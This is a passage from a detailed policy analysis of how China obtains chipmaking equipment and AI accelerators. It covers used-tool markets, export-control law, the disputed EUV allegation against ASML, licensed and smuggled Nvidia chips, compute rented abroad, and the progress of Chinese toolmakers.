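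The grouping is less clear for lithography, which the study uses as an example of both standard and customised equipment. Its account of buyers also fits companies that can order new machines freely better than it fits Chinese fabs under export controls, which may be unable to get a new machine at all. ETNews reports that Chinese chipmakers have long used second-hand equipment to make up for limits on foreign supply. The study is therefore a better guide to what sellers offer than to what restricted buyers will try to use.

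### Prices and flows since 2020

Thubron's *China turns to Japan for semiconductor equipment, avoiding US restrictions* relayed a Nikkei report from early 2021, a few months after the United States restricted sales to SMIC. Japanese dealers' prices had risen 20 per cent in a year, and prices of core equipment such as lithography machines had tripled. One dealer said machines that had been almost worthless several years earlier now sold for 100 million yen (about $940,000). Chinese buyers put some of the older machines into storage.

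That report also contains the often repeated claim that nearly 90 per cent of used machines go to China. The claim came from one unnamed source at a Japanese leasing company, who said only that the machines "appear to be headed to China". The source was probably describing the Japanese market, and the report gives no count to support the figure. The figure is weak evidence even for 2021, and it doesn't show where used machines go today.

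By spring 2022, prices of used lithography machines had doubled in two years, and a few items cost five times as much as before, Nikkei Asia reported. Much of the demand was for machines that process 200-millimetre wafers, an older size still common for car and appliance chips. Chipmakers worldwide spent $5.3 billion on equipment for these wafers in 2021, according to Tom's Hardware's *Prices of Used Semi Tools Soar as China Ups Investments*. Some machines more than 20 years old sold for as much as they had cost new.

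Long waits for new equipment help explain these prices. A new machine took 12 to 18 months to arrive, and a used one about a month. Suppose a new machine costs $5 million, takes 15 months to arrive and earns its owner $300,000 a month. If both take equally long to install, a used one that arrives after one month earns $4.2 million before the new one starts running. The buyer could therefore pay nearly the price of a new machine for the used one and still make more money than by waiting.

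In March 2024 the Financial Times reported that Samsung and SK Hynix, South Korea's two large memory makers, had stopped selling used equipment. The Korea Daily's *Samsung, SK hynix stop selling used chipmaking equipment to China* describes a halt in sales to Chinese buyers, while Asia Business Daily's *Samsung and SK Hynix Halt Sales of Used Semiconductor Equipment... US Awareness* describes a worldwide one. According to Mobile World Live, three equipment traders said the companies had been storing the machines in warehouses since 2022. The companies reportedly feared trouble with the US government, partly because some Chinese buyers were reselling equipment to Russia. PhoneArena's *Samsung, SK Hynix restrain from selling old chipmaking equipment* reported that SK Hynix had begun selling some machines again because it was running out of storage space.

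Public evidence on prices is thinner for 2025 and 2026, but the AI boom has tightened supply. ETNews reported in August 2026 that new machines again took more than a year to arrive. Toolmakers couldn't expand quickly, and they were short of some of the chips their machines need because AI data centres had priority. Samsung and SK Hynix were increasingly reusing machines they would once have sold, moving them to older chip lines or advanced packaging. New fabs in India and Vietnam were competing with Chinese buyers for the machines that reached the market. The shortage therefore limits Chinese purchases even where no law forbids them, though ETNews expects it to help Chinese toolmakers win orders.

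### Capacity, spare parts and designs

Used machines add the most capacity at older nodes. Etching, deposition and cleaning machines, along with dry scanners, can equip a plant for car or power chips without the newest technology. They affect AI chip supply mainly indirectly, because a fab that prints its coarser layers on used dry scanners can keep its immersion scanners for the fine layers of an accelerator. Samsung and SK Hynix also reuse old machines in packaging, which shows that old machines can contribute to modern products.

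Immersion scanners are the main exception, because a used one can print an accelerator's critical layers directly. PhoneArena describes a fear that someone could repair and tune a ten-year-old machine to make advanced chips. That fear is realistic for the NXT:1980i, which dates from the mid-2010s. But China bought most of its immersion scanners new, before the rules tightened, and a few used ones would add little to a fleet of several hundred.

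Spare parts matter most for machines whose makers have withdrawn support or need a licence to provide it. In advanced Chinese fabs, these include American etching, deposition and inspection machines and ASML's restricted scanners. A dismantled machine can supply wafer stages, power supplies and electronics even if its software licence is worthless. It is a less useful source of parts that wear out on a schedule, such as laser chambers.

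Toolmakers can also study a used machine to copy it. A machine from a dealer is well suited to this because nobody has to stop production to take it apart, and no engineer from the original maker comes to service it. In the unverified story of Chinese engineers who damaged an ASML scanner, TechSpot reports that visiting Dutch engineers quickly realised local staff had taken it apart and reassembled it.

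But having a machine to copy is only a small part of building one. Chinese companies have owned immersion scanners for more than a decade, yet Gilli and colleagues find that China still hasn't caught up in that technology. They argue that physical access can speed up work on individual components and reveal some design choices, but that a company can't learn from it how to keep heat and vibration in one part from disturbing the others. ASML and its suppliers learned this through decades of testing and failure, and much of that knowledge isn't written down. An ASML service engineer trains for close to a year before working alone, and one engineer detected an impending breakdown by feeling a slight distortion in a cooling hose.

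Chinese commentators disagree about how far reverse engineering has progressed. One quoted by Asia Times claims that researchers are gradually mastering key components, while others call immersion scanners exceptionally hard to copy. Chinese companies can probably learn more from used etching and deposition machines than from used scanners, because they already build complete etching and deposition machines and can compare foreign parts with their own. China has no commercial EUV machine, so even a single component could be valuable to study.

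### Why EUV machines rarely come up for sale

A large fab has many etching machines, and several companies have sold them for decades. Old ones come onto the market whenever a chipmaker upgrades or closes a line, and independent firms know how to repair them. Older scanners are scarcer because they stay in service for a long time, and lithography made up only 2 per cent of the MIT listings. But they have enough owners that some still come up for sale.

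ASML has built only about 340 EUV machines. A handful of chipmakers own nearly all of them and need them for their most profitable products, so a Chinese company would find very few used machines for sale even without export controls. A seller would need ASML to move and reinstall the machine, and the buyer would need ASML's software and service to use it in production, so ASML would know about every serious offer. According to TechSpot, no outside organisation has reproduced the software integration that high-volume production requires.

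### Resale law and tracking

Export control lists describe machines by what they can do, so a scanner stays on the list when it is sold second-hand. US rules also apply to American goods abroad. They treat a shipment from one foreign country to another as a re-export, and a change of user or use within one country as an in-country transfer. Either can require a licence. If a South Korean company with a fab in China sold an American etching machine to SMIC, it could still need a US licence even if the machine never left China.

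The Netherlands controls the export of Dutch-made scanners from its own territory. If a fab in South Korea later sells one to China, South Korean export law applies, and the Dutch government has to rely on any conditions it attached to the original licence. American law may also restrict the sale. The foreign direct product rule of December 2024 exempts shipments from the Netherlands and Japan, but not from South Korea. A used scanner going from South Korea to China could therefore need an American licence, even though the same model shipped from the Netherlands would need only a Dutch one.

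Long chains of sellers make these rules hard to enforce. A fab may sell to a leasing company, which sells to a dealer, which sells to a trading company in a third country. Each seller may know only the next buyer, but an end-use rule depends on what the exporter knows about the final buyer. According to Tom's Hardware, Representative Baumgartner says Chinese firms exploit such gaps through front companies and third-country routes. A countrywide control would ease this problem for sales into China.

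For machines that companies may still sell to China, the House Select Committee on the CCP also recommended requiring exporters to sell only to the final user, notify the Commerce Department and install technology that tracks the machine's location. The first requirement would stop dealers from buying machines for resale. Location tracking would be easier for new machines than for the thousands already in use.

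Toolmakers know the most about the machines they service themselves. A toolmaker may lose track of a 15-year-old etching machine once an independent firm takes over its maintenance. Tracking therefore works best for EUV machines, which ASML monitors online and owners rarely resell, and worst for the older equipment that makes up most of the used market.

### The EUV allegation of June 2026

On 19 June 2026 Bloomberg reported that US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had told ASML's leaders he was concerned that an EUV machine might have reached China. Hindustan Times carried the report as *US tells Dutch chipmaker ASML it's concerned China may have top chip tool*. According to the report, one of the meetings took place in April, before the matter became public.

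Unnamed senior US officials made a different accusation, telling Bloomberg they had evidence that ASML had shipped to China special equipment for transporting EUV machines, as well as components that could work in one. They wouldn't show the evidence, which they called too sensitive, or say whether they had seen any sign of a complete machine. They also wouldn't explain why the US government hadn't taken tougher action if it had such evidence.

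ASML denied both accusations. After the April meeting, it circulated a document in Washington listing 314 EUV machines in operation, 26 decommissioned and none in China. In the document, ASML also cited its online monitoring and its control over moving the machines. A spokesperson said ASML had never shipped to China any component, module or equipment "specially designed" for an EUV machine.

The monitoring is good evidence that the machines in operation are accounted for, since a chipmaker could hardly lose one without ASML noticing. It is less helpful for the 26 decommissioned machines, which presumably no longer send data, so ASML has to rely on its records of where they went. The denial about components does not cover parts that fit both EUV and older scanners, or anything a supplier or customer might have sold.

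ASML had still received no evidence for the claim by early July, despite repeated requests, according to *Has China obtained the world's most important machine?*, an Economist article in Hindustan Times. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, visited Washington in late June and said on 2 July that his government wasn't investigating the claim. Some people briefed on it called it "unverified" yet "not unfounded". Many industry experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had gone to China, but some believed that components might have, through ASML's suppliers or other companies. Others suspected that the dispute was really about ASML's largely lawful sales of older scanners. Gilli and colleagues wrote on 29 July that no supporting evidence had become public.

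Both sides have interests that are a reason to treat their claims with caution. ASML has a business to protect, and some European officials and executives believe that the Trump administration wants to pressure the company into moving more work to the United States. On the public evidence, it is unlikely that a complete EUV machine is in China, because it would have had to leave one of a few owners and be transported without ASML's help and without the company's records showing the move.

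Smuggling components is more plausible than smuggling whole machines. China's reported EUV prototype combines parts from many sources, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's reverse-engineered Frankenstein EUV chipmaking tool hasn't produced a single chip*, although that doesn't show that any came from ASML. Parts are also much harder to trace. ASML can account for 340 machines, but Gilli and colleagues estimate that each contains roughly 700,000 parts, and engineers regularly remove some for repair or replacement.

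## Resold, smuggled and licensed AI chips

Controls on lithography scanners, memory and servicing limit how many AI chips China can make. But Chinese AI developers can buy foreign chips, either smuggled or allowed by the US government, repair old ones, or rent computing power abroad. Excluding repairs, which nobody has counted, these routes have given China about twice as much computing power as its own chip companies have.

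That comparison comes from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which measures computing power in H100 equivalents. China's total was about 2.8 million around the end of 2025, or roughly an eighth of the world's AI computing power. The unit compares chips only by how many 8-bit calculations they can do per second and ignores memory, so it undervalues chips that are good at running trained models. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a higher estimate for smuggling.

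| Source of computing power | Estimate, in H100s | 90% range | Relative to Chinese companies' chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese companies' accelerators | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | 100% |
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 51% |
| Smuggled chips, from ChinaTalk | 452,000 | 193,500–1.3 million | 50% |
| Smuggled chips, from Epoch AI | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | 73% |
| Computing rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1.8 million | 113% |

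The first row includes Huawei accelerators with TSMC dies, so China's fabs made less than it suggests.

### Legal sales, from the A800 to the H200

The figure for legal imports is the most reliable of the figures for foreign sources because the sellers are public companies that report their sales. It is least certain for the A100, which Nvidia sold worldwide before the United States restricted it in October 2022.

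Nvidia then designed weaker chips for China. The A800 and H800 calculated about as fast as the models they replaced but had slower connections to other chips. Chinese companies bought roughly 237,000 of them before the United States restricted them too in October 2023. Their successor, the H20, had about 15 per cent of the H200's arithmetic power but unusually fast memory. China bought about 1.5 million H20s, which together have the arithmetic power of only 224,000 H100s. But ChinaTalk considers an H20 arguably better than an H100 for running models.

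In April 2025 the US government blocked sales of Nvidia's H20 chip to China. It allowed them again that summer after Nvidia agreed to hand over 15 per cent of the revenue, according to Observer's *Nvidia Tops Wall Street Estimates* (2025). Beijing then objected to the chip on security grounds, and Nvidia reportedly stopped making it.

President Trump allowed sales of the much stronger H200 in December 2025. Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened* reports that officials hoped to slow China's push for its own chips while keeping newer Nvidia models out of reach. The formal rule followed in January 2026 and replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the main conditions:

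- Exports could not reduce the production capacity available to American customers.
- Shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the quantity shipped to US customers for domestic use.
- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips.
- The chips had to enter the United States first, where the government collected a 25 per cent tariff.

By 11 May the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, according to licensing records described in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Tencent could buy 150,000 and Alibaba 75,000. An H200 does as many calculations per second as an H100, so the approved chips would have nearly matched everything in the first row of the table. But none had shipped by that date.

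Beijing became the main obstacle to H200 imports. In July, The Information reported that Chinese officials might approve fewer than 200,000 of the chips in total. By November, about 600,000 were in Hong Kong without permission to enter mainland China, according to two unnamed sources in CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each.

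On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping the H200 and all its other licensed Hopper-generation data-centre chips. She gave no reason. Sales of these products to China were $2.4 billion in the quarter to 25 October, about 2 per cent of Nvidia's revenue, according to CBS News' *Nvidia says it will stop selling some AI data center chips*. At an assumed $30,000 each, that would pay for 80,000 H200s, far fewer than the reported stock in Hong Kong. Nvidia may have sold some of that stock in an earlier quarter or not yet counted it as revenue, or the sources may have overstated it.

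The US rule still lets companies apply to sell the H200 to China, so Nvidia could resume shipments without a change in the law. Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips remain barred from China.

### Estimates of smuggling

Epoch AI estimated smuggling in two ways. It first added up the chips that indictments and press investigations describe as diverted or missing in 2024 and 2025, which came to the equivalent of almost 300,000 H100s. It then reduced the figure for false allegations and chips that may never have reached China, and raised it for cases that nobody had discovered:

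*smuggled chips = alleged chips × share that reached China ÷ share of smuggling detected*

The estimate of total smuggling depends most on the share that investigators detect. If the known cases brought chips equivalent to 130,000 H100s into China, and investigators detect a quarter of all smuggling, as Epoch AI's central estimate assumes, the total is 520,000. It is 1.3 million if they detect a tenth and about 160,000 if they detect 80 per cent. Epoch AI based its central rate partly on studies of tax evasion and corporate fraud because there is no direct evidence for chips.

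The second method starts with the sellers in China, where trading restricted chips is legal. Reporters had found 70 to 100 of these sellers in 2024. Epoch AI multiplied the likely number of sellers by the number of chips each might handle in a year, from about 200 to 12,000. The median estimate was 700,000 H100s, compared with 530,000 from the first method. The figure in the table blends the two estimates.

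The published estimates agree partly because they share evidence. CNAS (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024. ChinaTalk built on that figure, and Epoch AI used CNAS's method of counting sellers. One new case can also change an estimate substantially. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 rose from 240,000 to 312,000 H100s after American prosecutors charged employees of the server maker Supermicro.

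Customs data provide a more independent check. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. If the missing $3.2 billion was all servers like those in the Supermicro case, it would represent about 180,000 H100s. The gap could have other causes, but it makes the lowest estimates of smuggling harder to believe.

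Shipments that researchers can trace individually are far smaller. C4ADS (2026), a Washington research organisation, found 50 shipments worth $13.4 million that went to Hong Kong and China through Vietnam, India and Malaysia between 2023 and 2025. It also found that Chinese universities and research institutes had bought at least 56 restricted chips in about six months. These purchases show that restricted chips reach state-linked laboratories, but they are little help in estimating the total.

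### Cases in court

The Supermicro case is by far the largest. The Justice Department accuses several employees of selling $2.5 billion worth of servers to an intermediary that sent most of them on to China. Epoch AI estimates that the servers held about 80,000 Nvidia chips, equivalent to 141,000 H100s. According to the indictment, $510 million worth of the servers reached China in April and May 2025. One contractor has pleaded guilty, according to a headline in NDTV Profit's *Banned From Top AI Chips, Chinese Giants Just Dropped $35 Billion*.

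The other cases are much smaller. A plea deal linked the company Hao Global to 1,776 H100s believed to have reached China. A case involving the company Janford Realtor concerned 400 A100s, equivalent to 126 H100s.

Megaspeed, a Singapore data-centre company, is not a defendant in any of these cases, but the number of chips involved is larger than in any of them except the Supermicro case. Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, while Nvidia's own inspections found equipment equivalent to about 86,000. The missing 50,000 may not all have gone to China. The Commerce Department put Megaspeed and six other South-East Asian companies on the Entity List on 23 November 2026. A week later Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, conceded under oath that some Nvidia chips had been diverted to China, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in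 export controls*. He maintained that Nvidia had never knowingly sold restricted chips to a customer it expected to divert them.

### Used chips and repairs

Nobody has published a good estimate of China's trade in used accelerators, and estimates of smuggling don't separate used chips from new ones. Used chips add to the country's total only when they come from abroad, not when one Chinese company sells them to another. As with used machines, exporting a used H100 to China requires the same licence as exporting a new one.

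China's domestic second-hand market could include some of the roughly 319,000 older chips, A100s and A800s, that the country imported legally before export rules stopped sales of each model. If all of them still worked, they would provide as much computing power as about 100,000 H100s, or 11 per cent of the total in Chinese companies' accelerators.

Repairs keep more AI chips in use in China. ChinaTalk counts AI chips in the country equivalent to about 1.8 million H100s, without subtracting those that have burned out. If repairs cut the share lost each year by five percentage points, they would save the equivalent of 90,000 H100s a year. Nvidia doesn't service smuggled chips, and ChinaTalk doesn't determine how well other engineers can repair them. One failed chip can also idle others, because a large training run needs thousands to work together. Smuggled chips may therefore be less useful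 for training than the same number of chips that Nvidia services.

### Renting computing power abroad

Chinese companies that can't import Blackwell chips have been able to rent them in Malaysia. The US government had advised that supplying computing power was not an export, because the customer received no hardware, software or technology, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

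ChinaTalk estimated how much compute Chinese companies rent by adding up known or planned data centres that serve them, then allowing for unreported ones. The largest uncertainty is a cluster in the Malaysian state of Johor for ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. A May 2026 post, *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, instead took cloud providers' total capacity and subtracted what American AI laboratories rent. Outsiders know so little that its range for China's possible use runs from 670,000 to 9 million H100s, and the upper figure is only a limit on what Chinese companies could rent.

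ChinaTalk doubts that China can use foreign data centres for large training runs, because long distances delay data transfer. This objection seems weak because a company can copy its data to the data centre before training begins. TechSpot reports that Alibaba and ByteDance already train models in South-East Asia.

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule to restrict such rentals. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre if it knows the centre will give Chinese-based or Chinese-owned companies access to more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026) puts the threshold at about 750 H100s. The rule also covers chips already installed if the operator starts renting them to such customers, according to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing*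 (2026). Operators that already serve these customers have 90 days from 19 November 2026 to get a licence.

Most advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could cost Nvidia $44–62 billion in data-centre revenue next year, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). That is at least four times the annual rate of Nvidia's licensed sales to China before those sales stopped. But Kress expected Nvidia to lose no revenue, because other customers would buy the chips.

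The rule may face a legal challenge. The Commerce Department earlier supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it lacked the authority to control rented computing. The House has passed the bill.

### The Chip Security Act and the AI Overwatch Act

Both bills, along with the MATCH Act, are in the defence package that Congress is expected to vote on in December. The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require either location tracking for advanced chips sent abroad or monitoring of the owner's inventory. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that export controls rely on someone being able to detect diversion after a sale but don't provide the means to do it.

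An industry group that includes Nvidia had called chip tracking untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require smaller cloud companies outside the United States to run software that can report a processor's location for government audits, Eastland reports. Such software could have exposed a gap like Megaspeed's much sooner. But a chip's location doesn't show who is using it, so tracking would do little about rented computing unless operators also checked their customers.

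As first introduced, the AI Overwatch Act would require the Commerce Department to notify congressional committees at least 30 days before approving certain chip exports, according to Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Congress could then block a licence by joint resolution, which the president could veto. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved that version by 42 votes to 2 in January.

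The version now in the defence package is a more direct ban. Eastland reports that it is meant to stop sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months, and to limit remote access. Lau and colleagues describe a revised draft that would permanently ban the most advanced chips. Eastland reports that the H200 falls below the limit, so this ban would not resolve the dispute over licensed sales.

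### Whether licensed sales hold Huawei back

Huang and others who favour licensed sales argue that Chinese companies will keep building on Nvidia's software if they can buy its chips, and that shutting Nvidia out gives Huawei a protected home market in which to grow and improve. Opponents reply that licensed chips relieve the shortage that the controls on machines and memory are meant to create. The effect on China's computing power depends on how far the licensed chips displace Chinese ones:

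*net gain for China = licensed chips − Chinese chips that go unmade because of them*

For now the last term is probably close to zero, because Huawei would sell nearly everything it can make with or without competition from the H200. It has a backlog of orders and too little memory to fill them, so if one customer switches to Nvidia, Huawei can sell the chips to the next in line.

Buyers' behaviour supports this. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX PRO 5500s, a workstation card that Nvidia can still sell in China, for over $35 billion, according to The Indian Express' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over $35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders*. Chinese buyers had previously shown little interest in such weakened products, which cost too much for their performance. Nvidia has told partners to expect perhaps 5 to 10 per cent of what they requested. Companies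 that expect rationing often order more than they need, so the orders overstate demand. But prices also suggest a real shortage. By the end of October, sellers in China were asking over 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, three times the price a year earlier.

The same orders support part of Nvidia's argument. After four years of controls, China's largest internet companies still want Nvidia's products, even a card not designed for large data centres. But they also buy Huawei's chips.

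China's limits on Nvidia purchases weaken the claim that licensed sales would deprive Huawei of customers. Chinese officials have held back most of the H200s and told companies to prefer Chinese processors for running models, while allowing limited purchases for training. China therefore gets Nvidia chips for training, where its own are weakest, and Huawei would have a protected market for running models, where it can compete, even if the United States licensed every sale.

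Licensed sales can replace smuggling, and they leave a record of the buyer. Epoch AI notes that demand on the unofficial market seemed to fall after the United States lifted its H20 ban in July 2025. But the 880,000 chips approved by May exceed Epoch AI's central estimate for all smuggling in the previous two years, so licensed sales on that scale would add far more computing power than they could replace.

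The argument for licensed sales could become stronger later in the decade if Chinese memory production grows and Huawei makes more chips than it can sell. Each H200 sold might then take a customer from Huawei, but Beijing would also have more reason to block H200 imports.

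## New makers of chipmaking equipment

Chinese developers who rely on imported AI chips, whether licensed or smuggled, depend on foreign sellers. Chinese toolmakers could end that dependence by building the machines that China cannot buy under export controls. They have progressed quickly in etching and deposition but barely at all in lithography, where building a working machine is only the first step.

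### What a newcomer has to achieve

A scanner that prints a clean pattern in a laboratory may still be useless in a fab, because production requires it to meet every target at once. Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* gives the example of a machine with high resolution and ideal uniformity that can process only one wafer an hour. A fab also needs the scanner to match its other scanners and to run predictably for months. What it gets from the machine is a product of several numbers:

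*good wafers per day = wafers per hour × 24 × uptime × share of wafers within tolerance*

Suppose an established scanner prints 275 wafers an hour, runs 90 per cent of the time and prints 98 per cent of its wafers within tolerance. It makes about 5,800 good wafers a day. A newcomer's machine that prints 200 wafers an hour, with 70 per cent uptime and 85 per cent of wafers within tolerance, makes about 2,900. Each shortfall is moderate, but together they mean a fab would need about two of the newcomer's machines to replace one established scanner.

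The customer then has to requalify its process. According to Soha's *Cuộc đua máy quang khắc*, a chipmaker usually spends about a year evaluating and tuning an entirely new scanner and comparing it with its ASML machines before ordering more. Approving the scanner for each layer of a product takes at least another year. The toolmaker depends on this testing, as ASML did with EUV, but a fab has little reason to test a machine that is worse than the one it has.

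A lower price rarely makes up for lost yield. ASML's advanced immersion scanners cost about $82.5 million on average, so a rival's 20 per cent discount would save the buyer $16.5 million. One scanner can do the immersion work for about 42,000 wafers a year, under the assumptions used earlier for Chinese fabs. If each finished wafer is worth $10,000, losing one percentage point of yield costs $4.2 million a year, which cancels the discount within four years.

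### Nikon's place in the market

Nikon has had a working immersion scanner for years but sells almost none. Clubic's *Lithographie : Nikon attaque ASML par les prix* reports that Nikon sold 41.6 per cent of the world's lithography machines in 2001 and ASML 22.4 per cent. By 2024, ASML had 98.7 per cent of the immersion market and Nikon 1.3 per cent, according to data the AI Futures Project uses. In the year to March 2026, Nikon sold 22 new and 5 refurbished chip lithography machines of all types in a world market of 570. Van Gerven's *Nikon aims to win back ArF litho business* (2026) reports that only three were dry argon fluoride scanners and none were immersion scanners.

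ASML's bet on EUV, which Clubic credits for the reversal, can't fully explain it, because ASML had overtaken Nikon by about 2011, eight years before any fab used EUV in commercial production. Tom's Hardware's *Nikon weaponizes lower prices to break ASML's lithography monopoly* also points to ASML's long research partnerships with chipmakers. Nikon relied heavily on Intel, which once placed up to 80 per cent of Nikon's argon fluoride orders and later cut its spending.

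The engineer @lithos_graphein considers Nikon's immersion scanners as good as ASML's but says Nikon still can't get them into advanced fabs. One likely reason is the difficulty of matching scanners from different makers. Every lens distorts the image slightly, so a fab that prints one layer on an ASML scanner and the next on a Nikon has to correct for the difference. This gives a fab that already has many ASML scanners a reason to keep buying from ASML.

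Nikon is now trying to remove that obstacle. It plans to launch a cheaper immersion scanner in its 2028 fiscal year, with a new lens and wafer stage and better compatibility with ASML's machines. TrendForce relays a report that Nikon is negotiating with several large chipmakers in the United States and Asia, and that some talks are close to producing purchase orders. Buyers would like a second supplier to keep prices down. But immersion controls already require agreement between Japan and the Netherlands, the home countries of Nikon and ASML, so Nikon's recovery would affect ASML's profits more than China's supply.

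### Chinese etching and deposition machines

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compared toolmakers' shares of the world market in 2019 and 2024. It used revenue figures that companies report to the research firm TechInsights, which fills gaps with public information and its own modelling. The table gives the main results for machines used in fabs.

| Type of machine | China's world share, 2024 | Change since 2019, in percentage points | Main Chinese suppliers | Leading country, 2024 |
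|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry etching | 11% | +9 | NAURA, AMEC | US 59% |
| Dry stripping, which removes used resist | 35% | +17 | Mattson, NAURA | China and Japan, 35% each |
| Physical vapour deposition, which moves atoms from a solid source onto the wafer | 10% | +9 | NAURA | US 86% |
| Chemical vapour deposition, which forms films from reacting gases | 7% | +6 | Piotech, NAURA | US 78% |
| Atomic layer deposition, which builds films one layer of atoms at a time | Under 1% | None | | |
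| Polishing, which flattens the wafer between layers | About 11% in 2023 | +8 | Hwatsing | US 60% |
| Lithography | 4% of i-line machines, the oldest type | Almost none overall | SMEE | Netherlands 79% of all lithography |

China's largest share is in dry stripping, where the leading supplier is Mattson, an American company that Beijing E-Town bought in 2016. That market was worth about $300 million in 2024, compared with $18.5 billion for dry etching. China's gains in dry etching matter much more. NAURA and AMEC each reached about 5 per cent of the world dry etching market, while every other country's share fell.

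CSET warns that market share lags behind innovation and doesn't show what a company's machines can do. The data also leave out machines that a group builds only for its own use, so they could miss work at Huawei. They don't show where machines were sold, so they understate how far Chinese fabs have switched to Chinese machines. If those fabs bought two-fifths of the world's dry etching machines and Chinese companies sold only at home, an 11 per cent world share would be about 27 per cent of the Chinese market.

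Direct estimates for the Chinese market vary. For 2023, CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* calculated that local companies supplied 9.6 per cent of the equipment bought in China, while the broker Bernstein put the share at 15 per cent. Bernstein now estimates that it rose from under a tenth in 2021 to over a quarter in 2026, Hindustan Times reports. China's semiconductor industry association puts it at 35 per cent for 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined*. The association and Bernstein must be counting different things, but both show the share at least doubling within a few years.

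By the association's count, local suppliers' market share passed 40 per cent in etching and thin-film deposition in 2025. Their share was 25 per cent in measurement and 18 per cent in lithography, where most of the machines were for older chips or packaging. Since the end of 2025, companies adding fab capacity in China have had to buy at least half the equipment from local suppliers, so these shares will probably keep rising.

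It is hard to establish which process nodes use Chinese-made machines. CSIS found these machines almost entirely in fabs making older chips. Nikkei Asia's *Can China build its own ASML?* reports that SMIC, which is expanding 14 nm and 7 nm production in Beijing, has replaced some foreign etching, deposition, measurement and polishing machines with Chinese ones. But Chinese companies sell almost no equipment for atomic layer deposition, which CSET considers critical for the most advanced processes. They can therefore probably supply machines for many steps of a 7 nm process, but not yet all of them.

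NAURA is the largest Chinese toolmaker, with revenue of 27.1 billion yuan (about $4 billion) in the first three quarters of 2025, compared with 6.1 billion yuan in all of 2020. Nikkei Asia ranks it sixth in the world, which fits the figures better than Tom's Hardware's ranking of fifth for 2025. The Tom's Hardware ranking puts NAURA ahead of KLA, which looks wrong because NAURA's revenue was running at about $5.3 billion a year and KLA's share of fab equipment sales was worth about $9.6 billion. NAURA's revenue also includes its solar and battery businesses, which CSIS's industry sources put at about 18 per cent of the total.

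SiCarrier, a Shenzhen company linked to Huawei, is trying to make many types of chipmaking machine. It showed about 30 products at a trade fair in March 2025, including etching, deposition and measurement machines but no lithography scanner. An affiliate, Yuliangsheng, does its lithography work.

Chinese fabs give local equipment makers help that foreign fabs would not. A NAURA engineer told Nikkei Asia that chipmakers pass on the data, formulas and settings from their foreign machines so that local suppliers can tune their own. SMIC and the memory maker CXMT have also accepted significant yield losses to keep testing local equipment.

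### The immersion scanner

Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), the oldest Chinese scanner maker, was founded in 2002. The only machines it has sold steadily are i-line machines, mainly for packaging. AI Futures Project finds that SMEE built a dry argon fluoride scanner for 90 nm chips in 2011 but has not sold any commercially since, although Tom's Hardware says the series was in mass production by May 2025. An executive told Nikkei Asia that an SMEE scanner they had seen in a customer's fab still didn't work properly after a year there.

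SMEE presented a more favourable record in November 2026, according to Global Times' *China's SMEE displays next-generation dry lithography platform at CIIE*. According to the company's own figures, chipmakers had produced more than 10 million wafers with its dry scanners, and the machines were available over 92 per cent of the time. If SMEE counts every pass through a machine as a wafer, ten scanners making a million passes a year each would reach that total in one year. SMEE also conceded that its machines still trailed foreign ones in overlay and throughput.

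Shanghai Aishengna, which has absorbed teams from SMEE and Yuliangsheng, now does the more advanced work. SMIC began testing a Yuliangsheng immersion scanner in 2025. The Financial Times compared the scanner with ASML's NXT:1950i, a model from the late 2000s, and reported that SMIC was using the Yuliangsheng machine with multi-patterning to make 7 nm-class chips. Potkin's *Exclusive-China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* reports a plan to build about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. According to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026), Aishengna has delivered the first five and fabs are validating them.

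Nobody has published the machine's throughput or overlay (how accurately it aligns each layer with the one below), and no chipmaker has confirmed using it in production. Whether it can print an accelerator's finest layers will depend on its overlay.

Aishengna also depends on foreign parts. Tom's Hardware reports that many critical components come from Japan and that supply delays have limited output in 2026 to about five machines. To use a scanner, a fab also needs a matching coating and developing machine. According to Tom's Hardware's *Shanghai Aishengna named as the maker of China's first domestic immersion DUV* (2026), the Chinese company Kingsemi has reached 28 nm in that equipment. The article adds that Chinese suppliers have under 1 per cent of the immersion resist market, and that the head of one supplier expects mass production of the country's main advanced resists to take five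 years.

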